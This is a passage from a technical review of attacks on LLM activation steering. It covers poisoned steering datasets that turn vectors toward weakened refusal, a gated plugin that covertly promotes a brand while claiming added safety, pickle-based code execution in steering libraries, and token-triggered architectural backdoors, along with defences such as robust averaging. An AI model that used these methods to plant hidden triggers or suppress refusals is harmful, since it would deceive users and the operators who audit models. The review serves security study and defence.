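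Some independent evidence suggests that a steering vector can turn this far, about 29 degrees in the idealised case, and still steer toward its trait. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) added artificial points to the recorded activations so that the vector turned by a chosen angle in a random direction. Steering weakened as the angle grew, but the results varied widely, and in some cases a turned vector worked better on average than the original. They conclude that steering works within a cone of directions. An attacker can add a second effect by turning the vector within that cone.

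### Limits of the evidence

The attacker needs the model's gradients and word embeddings, which only open models provide. This restriction protects few of the people who load downloaded vectors into their own software, because they also need access to the model's activations and so are usually running an open model.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues did not test whether poisoned texts work on a model other than the one the attacker used. A vector is specific to one model, but a user could run the same 40 texts through a different model to compute a vector for it. The synonyms might then have no effect, because the attacker searched for ones that worked on the first model.

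Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, attacked concept activation vectors by making small changes to the example pictures. They altered pictures of corgis so that the activations moved towards those of honeycomb textures, and the analysis then wrongly indicated that "corgi" was an important concept for recognising honeycombs. In another test, they altered pictures of stripes using one network, and the altered pictures also hid the importance of stripes for recognising zebras in two networks with different designs. They describe the transfer as moderate. These results give some reason for caution, though they may not carry over to text, because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by tiny amounts.

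The largest model in the steering study has 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may represent refusal differently. Refusal was also the only target. Any other direction could replace r in the objective, such as one for flattery or for praising a product, but nobody has shown that synonyms can turn a vector far enough towards such directions.

One of the eight vectors, the lower-case vector for Gemma, hardly worked even before the attack. It produced lower-case text in only 14% of answers, so a user who tried it would probably have discarded it. The claim that the attack goes unnoticed therefore rests on the other seven. It also depends partly on how natural the edited texts look. The researchers judged this from examples and with an AI auditor, which flagged about 2% of the texts, but they did not test human readers. Most of the edits replace a word with one of similar meaning, such as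 "letter" with "message", but a few are strange, such as "recipe" becoming "receipt", and a patient reader might notice those.

### Corrupting whole pairs

Datasets can also go wrong in cruder ways. Programs that generate examples can produce rubbish, labels can get swapped, and someone may mix in pairs made for another purpose. Anderson and colleagues studied all three problems on Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. They used six behaviours from Anthropic's evaluation datasets, including power-seeking, survival instinct and willingness to coordinate with other AIs. For each behaviour, they corrupted up to 40% of the 800 training pairs, computed the vector from those 800, and tested it on another 200.

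The main measure was how strongly the steered model, given two answers, preferred the one that shows the behaviour. None of the six behaviours is refusal, so the study does not measure jailbreaks.

Simple averaging predicts much of what they found. Let p be the share of corrupted pairs and v the clean vector. If the corrupted pairs contain random text, their differences average to roughly zero, and the result is (1 − p)v. If their labels are swapped, each contributes −v, and the result is (1 − 2p)v. In both cases the vector becomes shorter but keeps its direction. If the corrupted pairs come from another behaviour with its own vector w, the result is (1 − p)v + pw, which points in a different direction. The table shows these predictions. Its last column assumes that w is as long as v and perpendicular to it.

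| Pairs corrupted | Length left: random text | Length left: swapped labels | Cosine with the injected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

The experiments broadly agreed. Random text shortened the vector somewhat but barely changed its direction, and had little effect on steering. Swapped labels shortened the vector much more and clearly weakened most behaviours once they affected over 20% of the pairs. Anderson and colleagues had fixed the steering strength in advance using the clean vector. A user who retuned it for the corrupted vector would recover most of the steering effect lost to either kind of corruption.

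Pairs from another behaviour did the most damage because they changed the vector's direction, which adjusting its strength cannot correct. The effect was clearest when the two behaviours had roughly opposite vectors. For example, pairs that steer towards incorrigibility weakened a vector for coordination with other AIs (the two had a cosine of −0.67) and pushed the Llama model towards incorrigibility. When the behaviours were similar, the changes were smaller and less regular, and some vectors improved. In a minority of cases on Mistral and OLMo, the injected behaviour did not increase.

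Overall, steering held up well until 10 to 20% of the pairs were corrupt. An attack that changes only 6% of the words could still do harm, because the 10 to 20% refers to pairs, not words. Anderson and colleagues replaced or relabelled whole pairs, without trying to choose the most damaging ones. Aidakhmetov and colleagues changed a few words in each text and chose each change for its effect on the vector.

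Under the averaging formula, an attacker who mixed in pairs contrasting harmless and harmful requests would have to replace about 35% of the dataset to reach a cosine of 0.48 with r, again assuming vectors of equal length at right angles. In a set of 20 pairs that means seven, so a user who opened a file labelled "Spanish" would find seven openly harmful requests. Using gradients to choose synonyms achieved the same cosine while every pair still appeared to be on topic.

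A vector can also point in the wrong direction when every example is genuine. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, on datasets that drew about 90% of their examples from one group of topics. With one common way of centring the data, the steering score fell from 0.565 on balanced data to 0.306 on the skewed data, and the vector's cosine with the topic direction reached 0.849, meaning that it mostly represented the topic. The paper's method, which filters out variation unrelated to the concept, scored 0.543 on the same skewed data and reduced the cosine to 0.071. An attacker might exploit such skew by selecting real texts instead of editing them, which would leave no edits to detect.

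### Robust averaging and its limits

A steering vector is usually computed as the difference between two averages, so an obvious defence is robust mean estimation, which replaces the ordinary average with one that resists bad data. Anderson and colleagues had the most success with a method from Lee and Valiant's *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions* (2022). The method makes a rough estimate of the centre, discards the points furthest from it, and averages the rest.

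With up to 30% random text, this method did as well as averaging only the uncorrupted pairs, which a real user could not do. It also repaired most of the damage from behaviours with opposite vectors, and most of the damage from swapped labels except when 40% of the pairs were affected. On clean data it changed almost nothing, so using it has little downside.

The robust average was less reliable when the injected behaviour resembled the intended one. For a wealth-seeking vector corrupted with power-seeking pairs, it was closer to power-seeking than the ordinary average was, because the method had discarded clean examples as outliers and kept the injected ones. An attacker who knew that users relied on this defence could choose a behaviour similar to the intended one.

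Most other robust estimators gave nearly the same result as the ordinary average. One of them, quantum entropy scoring, often found no outliers, although it had performed best on artificial data in an earlier comparison, *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025). Many such methods assume that uncorrupted data are Gaussian and that there are far more examples than dimensions. Activations are not Gaussian, and these tests used 800 pairs in a space of thousands of dimensions. When Anderson and colleagues repeated two of the tests with 8,068 training pairs, corruption still had a clear effect and the Lee–Valiant method still removed only part of it.

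High dimensions also make bad examples harder to spot. If honest points have a standard deviation of 1 along each of d axes, they typically lie about √d from their average. Anderson and Phillips describe an attacker who places all the bad points in a tight cluster at that distance. No single point is suspiciously far away, but together they pull the average towards them because they are all on the same side.

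Word-level poisoning poses a more basic problem for robust estimators, which are designed for data where only a minority of examples are bad and the rest are untouched. Aidakhmetov and colleagues made about 120 changes with a limit on changes per text, so on average they must have edited more than half of the 40 texts. Neither group tested robust averaging against such edits, but there are theoretical reasons to doubt it would help much.

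In *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, Pittas and Pensia (2024) distinguish between changing a few data points arbitrarily and shifting all of them slightly. The adversary may replace a share ε of the points and shift the points by an average distance of up to ρ along any one direction. Good estimators can keep the error from replaced points small. But if the adversary moves every point by ρ in the same direction, the result looks exactly like clean data with a different average, so no estimator can avoid an error of about ρ.

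Synonym edits are closer to the second kind of corruption. In the earlier example, every text moved by 1 along r, so no text stood out from the others on its side of the comparison. Discarding the furthest texts would have left the shift in place. To detect the shift, a user needs information from outside the dataset, such as an independent estimate of the refusal direction or example texts they wrote themselves.

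## Steering plugins with a built-in trigger

An attacker who wants to choose a backdoor's trigger needs a gate as well as a vector. Researchers first built gates for ordinary purposes. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), Lee, Padhi and colleagues used one to make models refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones.

### Conditional steering

Adding a refusal vector to every prompt is a crude way to make a model safer. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a model steered like this declined to name two countries that use the euro. Their method, conditional activation steering or CAST, therefore uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v does the steering, and the condition vector c represents a class of prompts, such as harmful requests. They compute c from the model's activations on prompts inside and outside that class. The software adds v only if the activation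 h matches c:

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · αv

Here proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c, and sim is the cosine similarity. The function f is 1 if the similarity is above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. Because proj_c h points either along c or directly away from it, its similarity with h is just the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. (In practice they also apply a non-linear function to the projection, which changes the numbers but not the idea.)

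Suppose c = (1, 0) and θ = 0.5. An activation of (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6 with c, so the software adds v. An activation of (1, 4) has a cosine of about 0.24, so the software adds nothing. The change now depends on h, as a chosen trigger requires.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. Refusals of harmful prompts rose from 45.8% to 90.7% in a small Qwen 1.5 chat model and from 19.3% to 83.3% in Hermes 2 Pro. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by only 2.2 and 1.4 percentage points.

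The gate makes mistakes, though. Lee, Padhi and colleagues' online demonstration, *CAST*, makes Hermes 2 Pro refuse legal questions. Its four legal prompts have similarities between 0.030 and 0.035, and its four other prompts between 0.039 and 0.042. The software steers when the similarity is below 0.038, which sorts all eight prompts correctly, but the gap between the groups is narrow. When the researchers tuned the threshold on a larger set, the best F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.829 out of a possible 1.

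Some conditions are easier to detect than others. Lee and colleagues also reversed the gate, so that a model refused everything outside one topic. They found that this worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, and generally better for topics further in meaning from the rest. A distinctive topic would presumably also give an attacker a more reliable trigger.

The same tools can weaken a model's safeguards. Lee and colleagues reversed the sign of the behaviour vector to suppress refusals in chosen categories instead of adding them. If a publisher includes such a rule in a downloadable plugin without disclosing it, the plugin has a backdoor triggered by a topic.

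### A plugin with two vectors

The demonstration plugin from Yan and colleagues, which strengthens refusal and praises a brand to shoppers, works on this principle. It changes the activation at one layer:

h′ = h + α(g · v_atk + (1 − g) · v_ref)

The vector v_ref strengthens refusal, and v_atk promotes the brand. The gate g is always 0 or 1, so the plugin adds exactly one of them. A small controller G sets the gate:

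g = 1 if ‖G(h)‖ > τ, and 0 otherwise

G is a single linear layer applied to h, the activation at the last token. The plugin compares the length of G's output vector with a threshold τ. Suppose G outputs only the first coordinate of h, and τ = 2. A shopping question with the activation (5, 1) gives a length of 5, so the plugin adds v_atk. A harmful request with the activation (1, 4) gives a length of 1, so the plugin adds v_ref.

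A controller is not suspicious in itself. *Guiding Giants* (2025), for instance, trains a small network that reads a model's activations and sets how strongly to steer at each layer. A user who found a controller in a safety plugin could reasonably assume it was part of the advertised function.

The refusal vector is the usual difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts. Yan and colleagues optimised the brand vector, with rewards for naming the brand, praising it and leaving out its competitors. Penalties kept the vector short and the model's predictions close to normal. On Llama-3.2-3B, using 100 training examples instead of 10 brought no consistent improvement. The model's weights don't change, so a user who compares them with the official release will find no difference.

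The formula has no neutral setting. When g is 0, the plugin adds the refusal vector, and g should be 0 for every input that is not about shopping, including a request for a recipe. Lee and colleagues introduced their gate because adding a refusal vector to every input makes a model refuse harmless requests. Yan and colleagues measured refusals only on safety-related questions, so it is unclear how often their plugin would refuse a recipe request, and users would soon uninstall a plugin that did so often.

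The opposite error could also matter. If someone phrased a harmful request as a shopping question, the gate might select the brand vector, and the model would lose the plugin's advertised extra protection. Yan and colleagues report no test of such requests and no error rate for the gate.

### Why the plugin does not add both vectors

An attacker could avoid the gate by adding v_atk + v_ref to every input, but each vector would then also affect the inputs meant for the other. Suppose again that a model refuses when an internal score is above 0, and that v_ref raises the score by 3 while v_atk happens to lower it by 2. A harmful request that starts at −2 ends at +1 with v_ref alone, so the model refuses it. With both vectors it ends at −1, and the model answers. A gate avoids this conflict by adding only one vector to each input.

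Lee and colleagues had run into a similar problem when they combined rules that removed refusal for some topics with rules that added it for others. The rules could conflict, and the added refusals became less reliable.

Yan and colleagues compared their plugin with four simpler combinations. Each adds one of two existing methods for strengthening refusal, from Guiding Giants and *AlphaSteer* (2025), to a brand vector computed in one of two ways. The table gives percentages. The plugin's results match those for Coca-Cola on Llama-3.2-3B elsewhere in the paper, so the first row gives that model's rates without a plugin.

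| | Brand mentioned | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No plugin | 38 | 74 |
| Refusal method alone | 22–31 | 92–94 |
| Brand vector alone | 87–89 | 64–78 |
| Both added together | 73–80 | 56–68 |
| Gated plugin | 91 | 100 |

With both added, the model refused fewer harmful requests than it did with no plugin, so a safety plugin with this effect would fail the first test of whether it makes the model safer.

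However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gate. None of the four combinations uses the plugin's own two vectors, so part of the plugin's lead may come from better vectors. The comparison lacks a test of the plugin with its gate removed and both vectors always on.

### What the success rates measure

The main experiment covered five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and six brands: Coca-Cola, Pepsi, Nike, Adidas, Tesla and Mercedes. Yan and colleagues define the ASR as the share of neutral consumer questions whose answers mention the brand. An unmodified model also mentions well-known brands, so its ASR is well above zero.

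For Coca-Cola on Llama-3.1-8B, the plugin raised the mention rate from 26.7% to 97.8%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 84% to 98%. For Nike on the same model, the mention rate rose from 48.9% to 100%, which is higher than the 97.8% maximum given in the abstract. The two figures are probably only one answer apart, since all the mention rates are multiples of 1/45, which suggests 45 questions per brand.

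An answer can mention a product without recommending it, so the paper also reports the share of these mentions that had a positive tone. For Coca-Cola on Llama-3.1-8B, this share rose from 41.7% to 95.5%. If there were 45 questions, the number of answers that mentioned the drink favourably rose from 5 to 42, or from 11% to 93% of all answers. This is stronger evidence of promotion than the ASR alone. Yan and colleagues also trained the vector to suppress competitors, but they do not report how often the answers named competitors.

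The next table averages their results over the six brands, in per cent. "Brand only" means the brand vector without the refusal function.

| Model | Mentions: no plugin | Mentions: brand only | Mentions: full plugin | Refusals: no plugin | Refusals: brand only | Refusals: full plugin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31 | 93 | 81 | 74 | 58 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29 | 100 | 94 | 84 | 81 | 98 |
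| Mistral-7B | 31 | 91 | 81 | 16 | 16 | 100 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 37 | 81 | 75 | 96 | 96 | 98 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 36 | 80 | 77 | 92 | 69 | 96 |

The full plugin raised average mention rates by 38 to 65 points. It also made every model refuse more of the harmful requests, especially Mistral-7B, which refused only 16% of them without it. A user who installed the plugin on Mistral for safety would see a large benefit.

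The gate seems to have sorted the harmful requests well. In each model, the full plugin had the same refusal rate for all six brands as a plugin with only the refusal function, as expected if every harmful request received the refusal vector. The gate may have done less well on shopping questions, since brand mentions were lower on average with the full plugin than with the brand vector alone. The gate makes a new decision at each step, so it could also switch to the refusal vector partway through an answer, whereas Lee and colleagues' gate keeps steering once its condition is met.

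Yan and colleagues write that refusals drop sharply when the plugin contains only the brand vector. Their results show this for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-14B, but the average drop for Llama-3.1-8B was under 3 points, and refusals did not change with any brand for Mistral-7B or Qwen-2.5-7B. How much the two functions interfere evidently depends on the model.

The effect also varied by brand. Mercedes's mention rate rose most, from 8.9% to 95.6% on Llama-3.1-8B, partly because the unmodified model rarely mentioned it. The smallest rise was for Adidas on Qwen-2.5-14B, from 53.3% to 71.1%. That 17.8-point gain is not far outside the noise, since the refusal-only plugin, which promotes nothing, changed mention rates by up to 13 points. A user could easily overlook a bias of that size toward a brand that the model already recommends half the time.

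### Unsupported claims about detection and defence

Yan and colleagues make two further claims with little evidence in the paper's first version, dated 27 October 2026. One is that the plugin is extremely stealthy because weight checks, content filters and perplexity tests fail to catch it. Weight checks would miss it because it doesn't change the weights. For content filters and perplexity tests, the evidence is an audit showing that steering libraries don't include them. The researchers didn't test any detector against the plugin, so nobody knows yet whether one would catch it. However, the paper reports that perplexity rises only slightly when the plugin acts at a well-chosen layer, which suggests that a perplexity test might miss it.

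Yan and colleagues also claim that a defence called Scrubbing reduces the ASR by 80%. They say it suppresses abnormal changes to activations and makes successive layers' changes orthogonal, but they give no algorithm or table of results. It is also unclear whether the 80% is a relative reduction or a drop in percentage points.

Both readings are odd. Averaged over all 30 combinations of model and brand, the mention rate was about 82% with the full plugin and 33% without a plugin. A perfect defence would return the model to normal, cutting the rate by about 49 percentage points, or 60%. An 80% cut would leave the model mentioning these brands less often than normal. The researchers may have tested the defence on a brand with a low starting rate, or measured success differently. Until they publish the details, the figure is not a reason to rely on the defence.

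### What a downloaded file can carry

The plugin differs from the vector files that hobbyists share because it needs software that runs its controller and chooses a vector. A control vector for llama.cpp comes in the GGUF format, which stores arrays of numbers and some descriptive information. How these are used depends on the program that loads the file. The *Basic usage* guide to steering-vectors, a Python library, shows that the user normally specifies only a vector, the layers it applies to, and a multiplier. None of these depends on the prompt.

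A plain vector file therefore has no place for a gate, though it can still weaken refusal, as a poisoned Spanish vector does.

This conclusion assumes that the software only adds the vector. If it ablates a direction instead, the change depends on the input. *Shipping a Behaviour Change in 20 Kilobytes*, a technical blog post, points out that ablation leaves an activation alone if it has no component along the direction. In a test on an input exactly at right angles to the direction, the activation changed by about two parts in a billion. Numbers alone can therefore have a selective effect, but ablation only removes something that the model already represents, and its effect grows smoothly with the size of the component. An attacker could not use it to insert praise for a chosen brand when a secret word appears.

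With two vectors, one can control how strongly the other is added. If a program read c and v from a file and computed h + (c · h)v, it would add a lot of v to inputs that match c strongly and almost none to the rest. The file would contain only numbers, but together with the program it would act as a soft gate.

Some libraries supply a complete gate. In IBM's library for conditional steering, Lee's *activation_steering*, a saved vector file contains the model type, a direction for each layer and variance statistics. The file holds no gate, because the thresholds and rules are set in the user's own code. However, the user may copy the publisher's recommended threshold, and cannot tell from the numbers which prompts a condition vector matches. A vector labelled as a detector of harmful requests could also respond to another topic. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues tested a tampered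 condition vector.

Vauban's *defend your model* describes another built-in gate that can detect a class of inputs with one direction and steer with another. The software also counts the tokens it steers in each answer. A user who saw a high count for harmless shopping questions would have reason to investigate.

Steering code can implement any trigger. Many Python tools steer a model through hooks, which are functions that run whenever a chosen layer produces its output. According to the steering-vectors documentation, hooks can change the computation of any model without altering its architecture. A hook can add a fixed vector, or it can check the activation first and choose among several vectors, as Yan and colleagues' plugin does.

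People who share vectors sometimes share code with them. In 2024 the Hugging Face user trollkotze published control vectors in *miqu-control-vectors*, alongside Python scripts and patches for llama.cpp and repeng. Nothing suggests that these were malicious, but a user who runs the scripts or applies the patches is trusting that code as well as the vectors.

An attacker could also put the gate in the code that defines the model, as *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) does. The user then doesn't need to install a separate plugin.

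### The audit of eight libraries

Yan and colleagues examined whether existing steering software would stop a malicious plugin, and found that none of the eight libraries checks a digital signature or a hash of the files it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and a signature ties the file to its publisher. These checks would expose tampering on the way to the user, but not a file that its own publisher had made harmful.

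They also report that four of the libraries can run code when they load a file. The risk comes mainly from pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects, because a pickle file can contain instructions that Python carries out during loading. Opening what a user thinks of as a vector file can therefore amount to running a program. The table shows their findings.

| Library | File format | Can run code on loading |
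|---|---|---|
| steering-vectors | pickle (.pt) | Yes |
| pyreft | pickle | Yes |
| vLLM-Lens | JSON or pickle | Yes |
| EasySteer | GGUF or JSON | Yes |
| rotalabs-steer | JSON and PyTorch .pt | No |
| repeng | GGUF | No |
| llama.cpp | GGUF | No |
| IBM activation-steering | JSON | No |

Two entries in the audit look inconsistent. EasySteer is marked as able to run code, and Yan and colleagues describe the four risky libraries as "pickle-based", but EasySteer's listed formats are GGUF and JSON, which are data formats. The rotalabs-steer library is marked as safe, but it uses .pt files, which the audit treats as pickle in the case of steering-vectors. The total of four may still be right, but anyone who relies on either library should check its loading code.

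The audit also found that none of the libraries limits the size of a vector, and that all of them let a plugin read and change any layer. All except llama.cpp can access the user's files. These findings are not very specific to steering, because any software that changes activations needs access to them, and Python programs normally run with the permissions of the person who starts them.

If a file can run code on the user's computer, the attacker has more direct options than steering, such as stealing passwords. A steering backdoor would appeal mostly to someone who wants to influence the model's answers for a long time without changing its weights. Brand promotion suits this aim because the user gets a plausible answer and has no reason to suspect tampering.

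There seems to be no publicly documented case of a malicious steering file. Yan and colleagues built their own plugin, and Aidakhmetov and colleagues list several places where people share vectors but poisoned their own datasets. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that such files do not exist. The audit examined the libraries, not the vectors people have uploaded, and a backdoor that favours one brand of shoe could go unnoticed for a long time.

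## Triggers hidden in model code

A downloaded model consists of its weights and a program that defines what to calculate with them. An architectural backdoor is a malicious rule in that program. The attacker doesn't poison the training data or change any learned weights.

Triggers hidden in model code began with image classifiers. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) introduced a rule that responds to a small checkerboard pattern. The pattern cut a classifier's accuracy from 80.2% to 10.0%, no better than guessing among ten classes, and the rule still worked after retraining models from scratch. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to any trigger and tested 12 designs. All 12 worked every time without reducing accuracy on normal pictures.

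### A steering vector behind a token detector

Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues combined this kind of rule with steering in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*. They attacked models that handle both text and pictures, by changing the activation at one layer:

φ̃(x) = φ(x) + s · T(x)

Here φ(x) is the normal activation for the input x, and s is a steering vector already multiplied by its strength. The detector T(x) is 1 if the input contains a token the attacker chose, and 0 otherwise.

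The vector is the usual difference in means, and 32 to 50 examples of each kind were enough to compute it for the question-answering attacks. For the refusal vector, the researchers paired every text prompt with the same black picture, because the victim's questions would come with pictures. The model therefore processed text and image together while they recorded its activations. In one test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, adding the black picture raised the success rate from 64.8% to 98.7%.

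They store s as a buffer, a set of numbers that the software saves alongside the weights but does not train. Ordinary models have buffers too, and tools that list only trainable parameters leave them out. The original weights are unchanged, but the saved file has at least one extra entry. A user would find it by comparing the full lists of entries in both files, but not by comparing only the weights they share.

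Every token in a model's vocabulary has a number, and the detector checks whether any token in the input has the trigger's number. The researchers wrote this check as ordinary arithmetic because an explicit "if" would stand out. Most participants in their code-review study overlooked the check.

### Why nothing changes without the trigger

When T is 0, the rule adds zero times s, so the activation doesn't change. Every later layer then produces the same output as in the original model. A benchmark of any size therefore can't reveal the backdoor unless one of its prompts contains the trigger.

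This holds exactly in the equation and almost exactly in the code. The published detector uses a smooth function that approximates 0 and 1, and its output for a wrong token is at most about 2 × 10⁻²². Computers usually store activations to between three and seven significant digits, so such a tiny multiple of s normally disappears in rounding. A less precise detector can noticeably reduce accuracy. When Langford and colleagues used detectors that were off by 0.1 on average, one design lowered an image classifier's accuracy from 92.96% to 90.76%, although others caused no loss.

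A gate that checks token numbers has no borderline cases, because the numbers are integers and even the nearest wrong one differs from the trigger by a full unit. A gate that reads activations, like Lee and colleagues', cannot be this precise, because an activation depends on the whole prompt and a harmless request can produce activations similar to those of a harmful one.

This precise matching does not account for meaning, so the detector can recognise a topic only if the attacker lists the words that people use for it. It may also miss its own trigger if someone capitalises or misspells the word, since that usually gives a different token.

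Honest users can also set off the backdoor by accident. In the refusal tests, the trigger was an everyday noun that occurs in many questions about pictures, so a released model would keep refusing ordinary questions and its users would soon complain. Briglia and colleagues don't explain how they treated test questions that already contained the word when they measured normal performance.

The trigger for image generation was a character from another alphabet that looks just like a Latin letter. Hardly anyone would type it by accident, which keeps the backdoor hidden, but the attacker has to type it or get a victim to paste text that contains it. A common word would reach many victims but risk discovery.

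### Results for questions about pictures

The first group of experiments used LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, which answer questions about pictures. The attacker tried to make the model refuse a harmless question, call a harmful picture harmless, or identify another maker's car as a BMW. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent with the trigger present.

| Aim | Test set | LLaVA | Qwen3-VL |
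|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | FineVision, 20,559 questions | 98.7 | 100 |
| Refuse | TextVQA, 5,730 questions | 99.8 | 100 |
| Call harmful pictures harmless | VHD11K, 9,000 pictures | 100 | 100 |
| Call harmful pictures harmless | HOD, 10,631 pictures | 100 | 100 |
| Name the wrong car brand | Stanford Cars, 7,517 pictures | 99.8 | 99.1 |

Briglia and colleagues report that accuracy without the trigger matched that of the unmodified models in all three cases. The equation predicts this, so the result confirms that they implemented the rule correctly but adds little other evidence.

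The result for harmful pictures is harder to interpret, because a vector that made the model answer "no" to any question would also have scored 100%. Every test picture was harmful, and an answer counted as a success if it began with "No". The researchers computed the vector from pictures that the model had correctly judged harmful or harmless, so it may encode the model's yes-or-no answer as much as its judgement of the picture. Asking an unrelated yes-or-no question with the trigger present would have helped to separate the two, but the paper reports no such control.

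To count in the car test, an answer had to name BMW and leave out the true make. The vector therefore overrode what the picture showed, a more drastic effect than the brand promotion in Yan and colleagues' plugin. It would also be easier to notice, because a user can look at the car.

The results depended heavily on steering strength. Doubling the strength that worked best for the car attack on LLaVA cut the success rate from 99.8% to 0%. At the highest strength tested, Qwen3-VL named BMW every time but wrote incoherent text. An architectural backdoor has its strength built in, unlike a shared vector file, so the attacker can calibrate it once before publishing the model.

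### Image generation and retrieval

The second group of experiments put the rule into the text encoders of three image generators. A text encoder turns the user's prompt into numbers that guide the drawing. The vectors pushed these numbers towards nudity or violence, and a separate vision-language model judged whether the pictures showed that content. The prompts included 10,481 everyday captions from COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, and 463 prompts from a cleaned version of MMA-Diffusion, a set of prompts for attacking image generators. The table gives the percentage of pictures with the unwanted content when the trigger was present.

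| Model | Nudity: COCO | Nudity: MMA | Violence: COCO | Violence: MMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 19.3 | 68.0 | 27.0 | 78.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 46.9 | 71.9 | 52.4 | 87.5 |
| FLUX-1 | 90.5 | 95.7 | 91.4 | 99.6 |

Without the trigger, the figures were below 1% for COCO and at most 7.8% for MMA. The attack works, but much less reliably on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with ordinary captions than on the question-answering models.

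Briglia and colleagues suggest that the newer generators are more vulnerable because they have an additional, more expressive text encoder. Their data don't establish this, because they steered FLUX-1 at eight times the strength they used for the other two generators. At the lower strength, only 18.1% of FLUX-1's MMA pictures showed nudity. Vectors for different models also differ in length, so even a comparison at equal strengths would not be fair.

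The retrieval experiment used BLIP, a model that ranks pictures by how well they match a written query. The aim was to change the gender of the people in the top result, using COCO pictures with gender labels. Steering towards women raised their share of top results from 15.2% to 65.1%, and steering towards men raised theirs from 30.8% to 75.9%.

Search quality fell sharply. The share of queries that returned the right picture first dropped from 34.8% to 11.7% in the first case and from 44.8% to 15.6% in the second. Some of this drop comes from the attack succeeding, because a query about a man counts as a miss if the top picture now shows a woman. A separate score for how well the top picture fits the query fell less, from about 0.50 to 0.43 or 0.44. Steering at later layers brought the target group's share close to 100%, but the model almost never found the right picture. An operator who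 monitored search quality would probably notice even the milder version if users triggered it often.

### How far the results apply to language models

The question-answering results are the most relevant to chatbots. In LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, the rule is in the language backbone, the transformer that generates the answer, and text and picture tokens share one residual stream. The equation doesn't require a picture, so the same rule should work in a text-only chat model, although every question in these tests came with a picture.

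Briglia and colleagues made models refuse harmless questions, whereas the usual worry about chatbots is that they will answer harmful ones. An attacker could instead use the anti-refusal direction as s. Earlier studies had shown that adding this direction constantly weakens refusal, so adding it only when a trigger token appears would very likely work too, but this paper did not test that.

The image-generation and retrieval results provide less evidence about chatbots because the steered components are text encoders, which don't generate answers and have no refusals to suppress. The results do show that one tampered component can affect every service that uses it, and many image generators share the same encoders.

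Some direct evidence comes from language models, but it concerns payloads other than steering vectors. In *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor*, Miah and Bi (2024) added a module that injects noise when it detects a trigger, and reported that it survived both fine-tuning and retraining. Noise can spoil an output but gives the attacker little control over what replaces it. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes a backdoor for servers that process several users' requests together, as they often do. It lets one user read or control another user's output, which a steering vector alone could not do.

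The closest case so far is only a claim, made in the abstract of a talk listed for the November conference of OWASP (2026), a software-security organisation. The speakers say they built an architectural backdoor into Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a language model that Cisco uses in security products, by inserting 136 kilobytes of new weights between two of its layers. They also say they informed Cisco. The added weights could hold about 17 vectors of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each, but the abstract is not enough to establish that the method is steering.

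An architectural backdoor may survive retraining but lose its intended effect if its payload is a steering vector. Fine-tuning doesn't change the detector or the buffer, so the software will still add s whenever the trigger appears. But s has its intended effect only in the activation space of the model it came from. Light fine-tuning may change that space very little. If someone retrained the model from scratch, s would point in an effectively random direction, and the trigger might produce nonsense instead of a refusal or a brand name. Bober-Irizar and colleagues avoided this problem because they only wanted to disrupt the classifier, and almost any large disturbance does that. Briglia and colleagues report no tests after fine-tuning or retraining.

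### What the victim has to run

The attack requires the victim to run the attacker's version of the model's code. Hugging Face's main software library makes this easy because a publisher can put custom code in the same repository as the weights, and the library runs it if the user turns on *trust_remote_code*. Many legitimate models need this option, including Microsoft's Phi-3.5-vision-instruct, so a request to turn it on is not suspicious in itself. An attacker can also publish a Python package that supposedly runs a popular model faster, and another project may then install it automatically as a dependency.

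A user who loads only the attacker's weights into a trusted implementation removes the rule. The trusted code neither detects the trigger nor adds the vector, so the stored vector has no effect, and the software may report it as an unexpected entry. Running the attacker's code with the official weights is less safe. In the published example, the malicious code would do nothing, because the vector is all zeros until the program loads the attacker's file, but another attacker could write the vector into the code itself.

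Avoiding Python code is not enough either. Developers often export a model as a computation graph, a file that contains the weights and a list of the operations to perform. Even if such a file cannot run arbitrary programs on the user's computer, it can contain the detector, because the detector consists of ordinary mathematical operations. Langford and colleagues designed their backdoors for cases where the victim trains the model and then compiles it into a graph.

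The remedy also requires a trusted implementation. For a new architecture, the publisher's code may be the only version available, so someone has to review it or write another. The tools that process the code can also introduce a backdoor. *ImpNet* (2022) describes one that enters through the compiler, the software that translates a model's definition into hardware instructions. The program that runs can then contain a backdoor even if the model's definition is clean.

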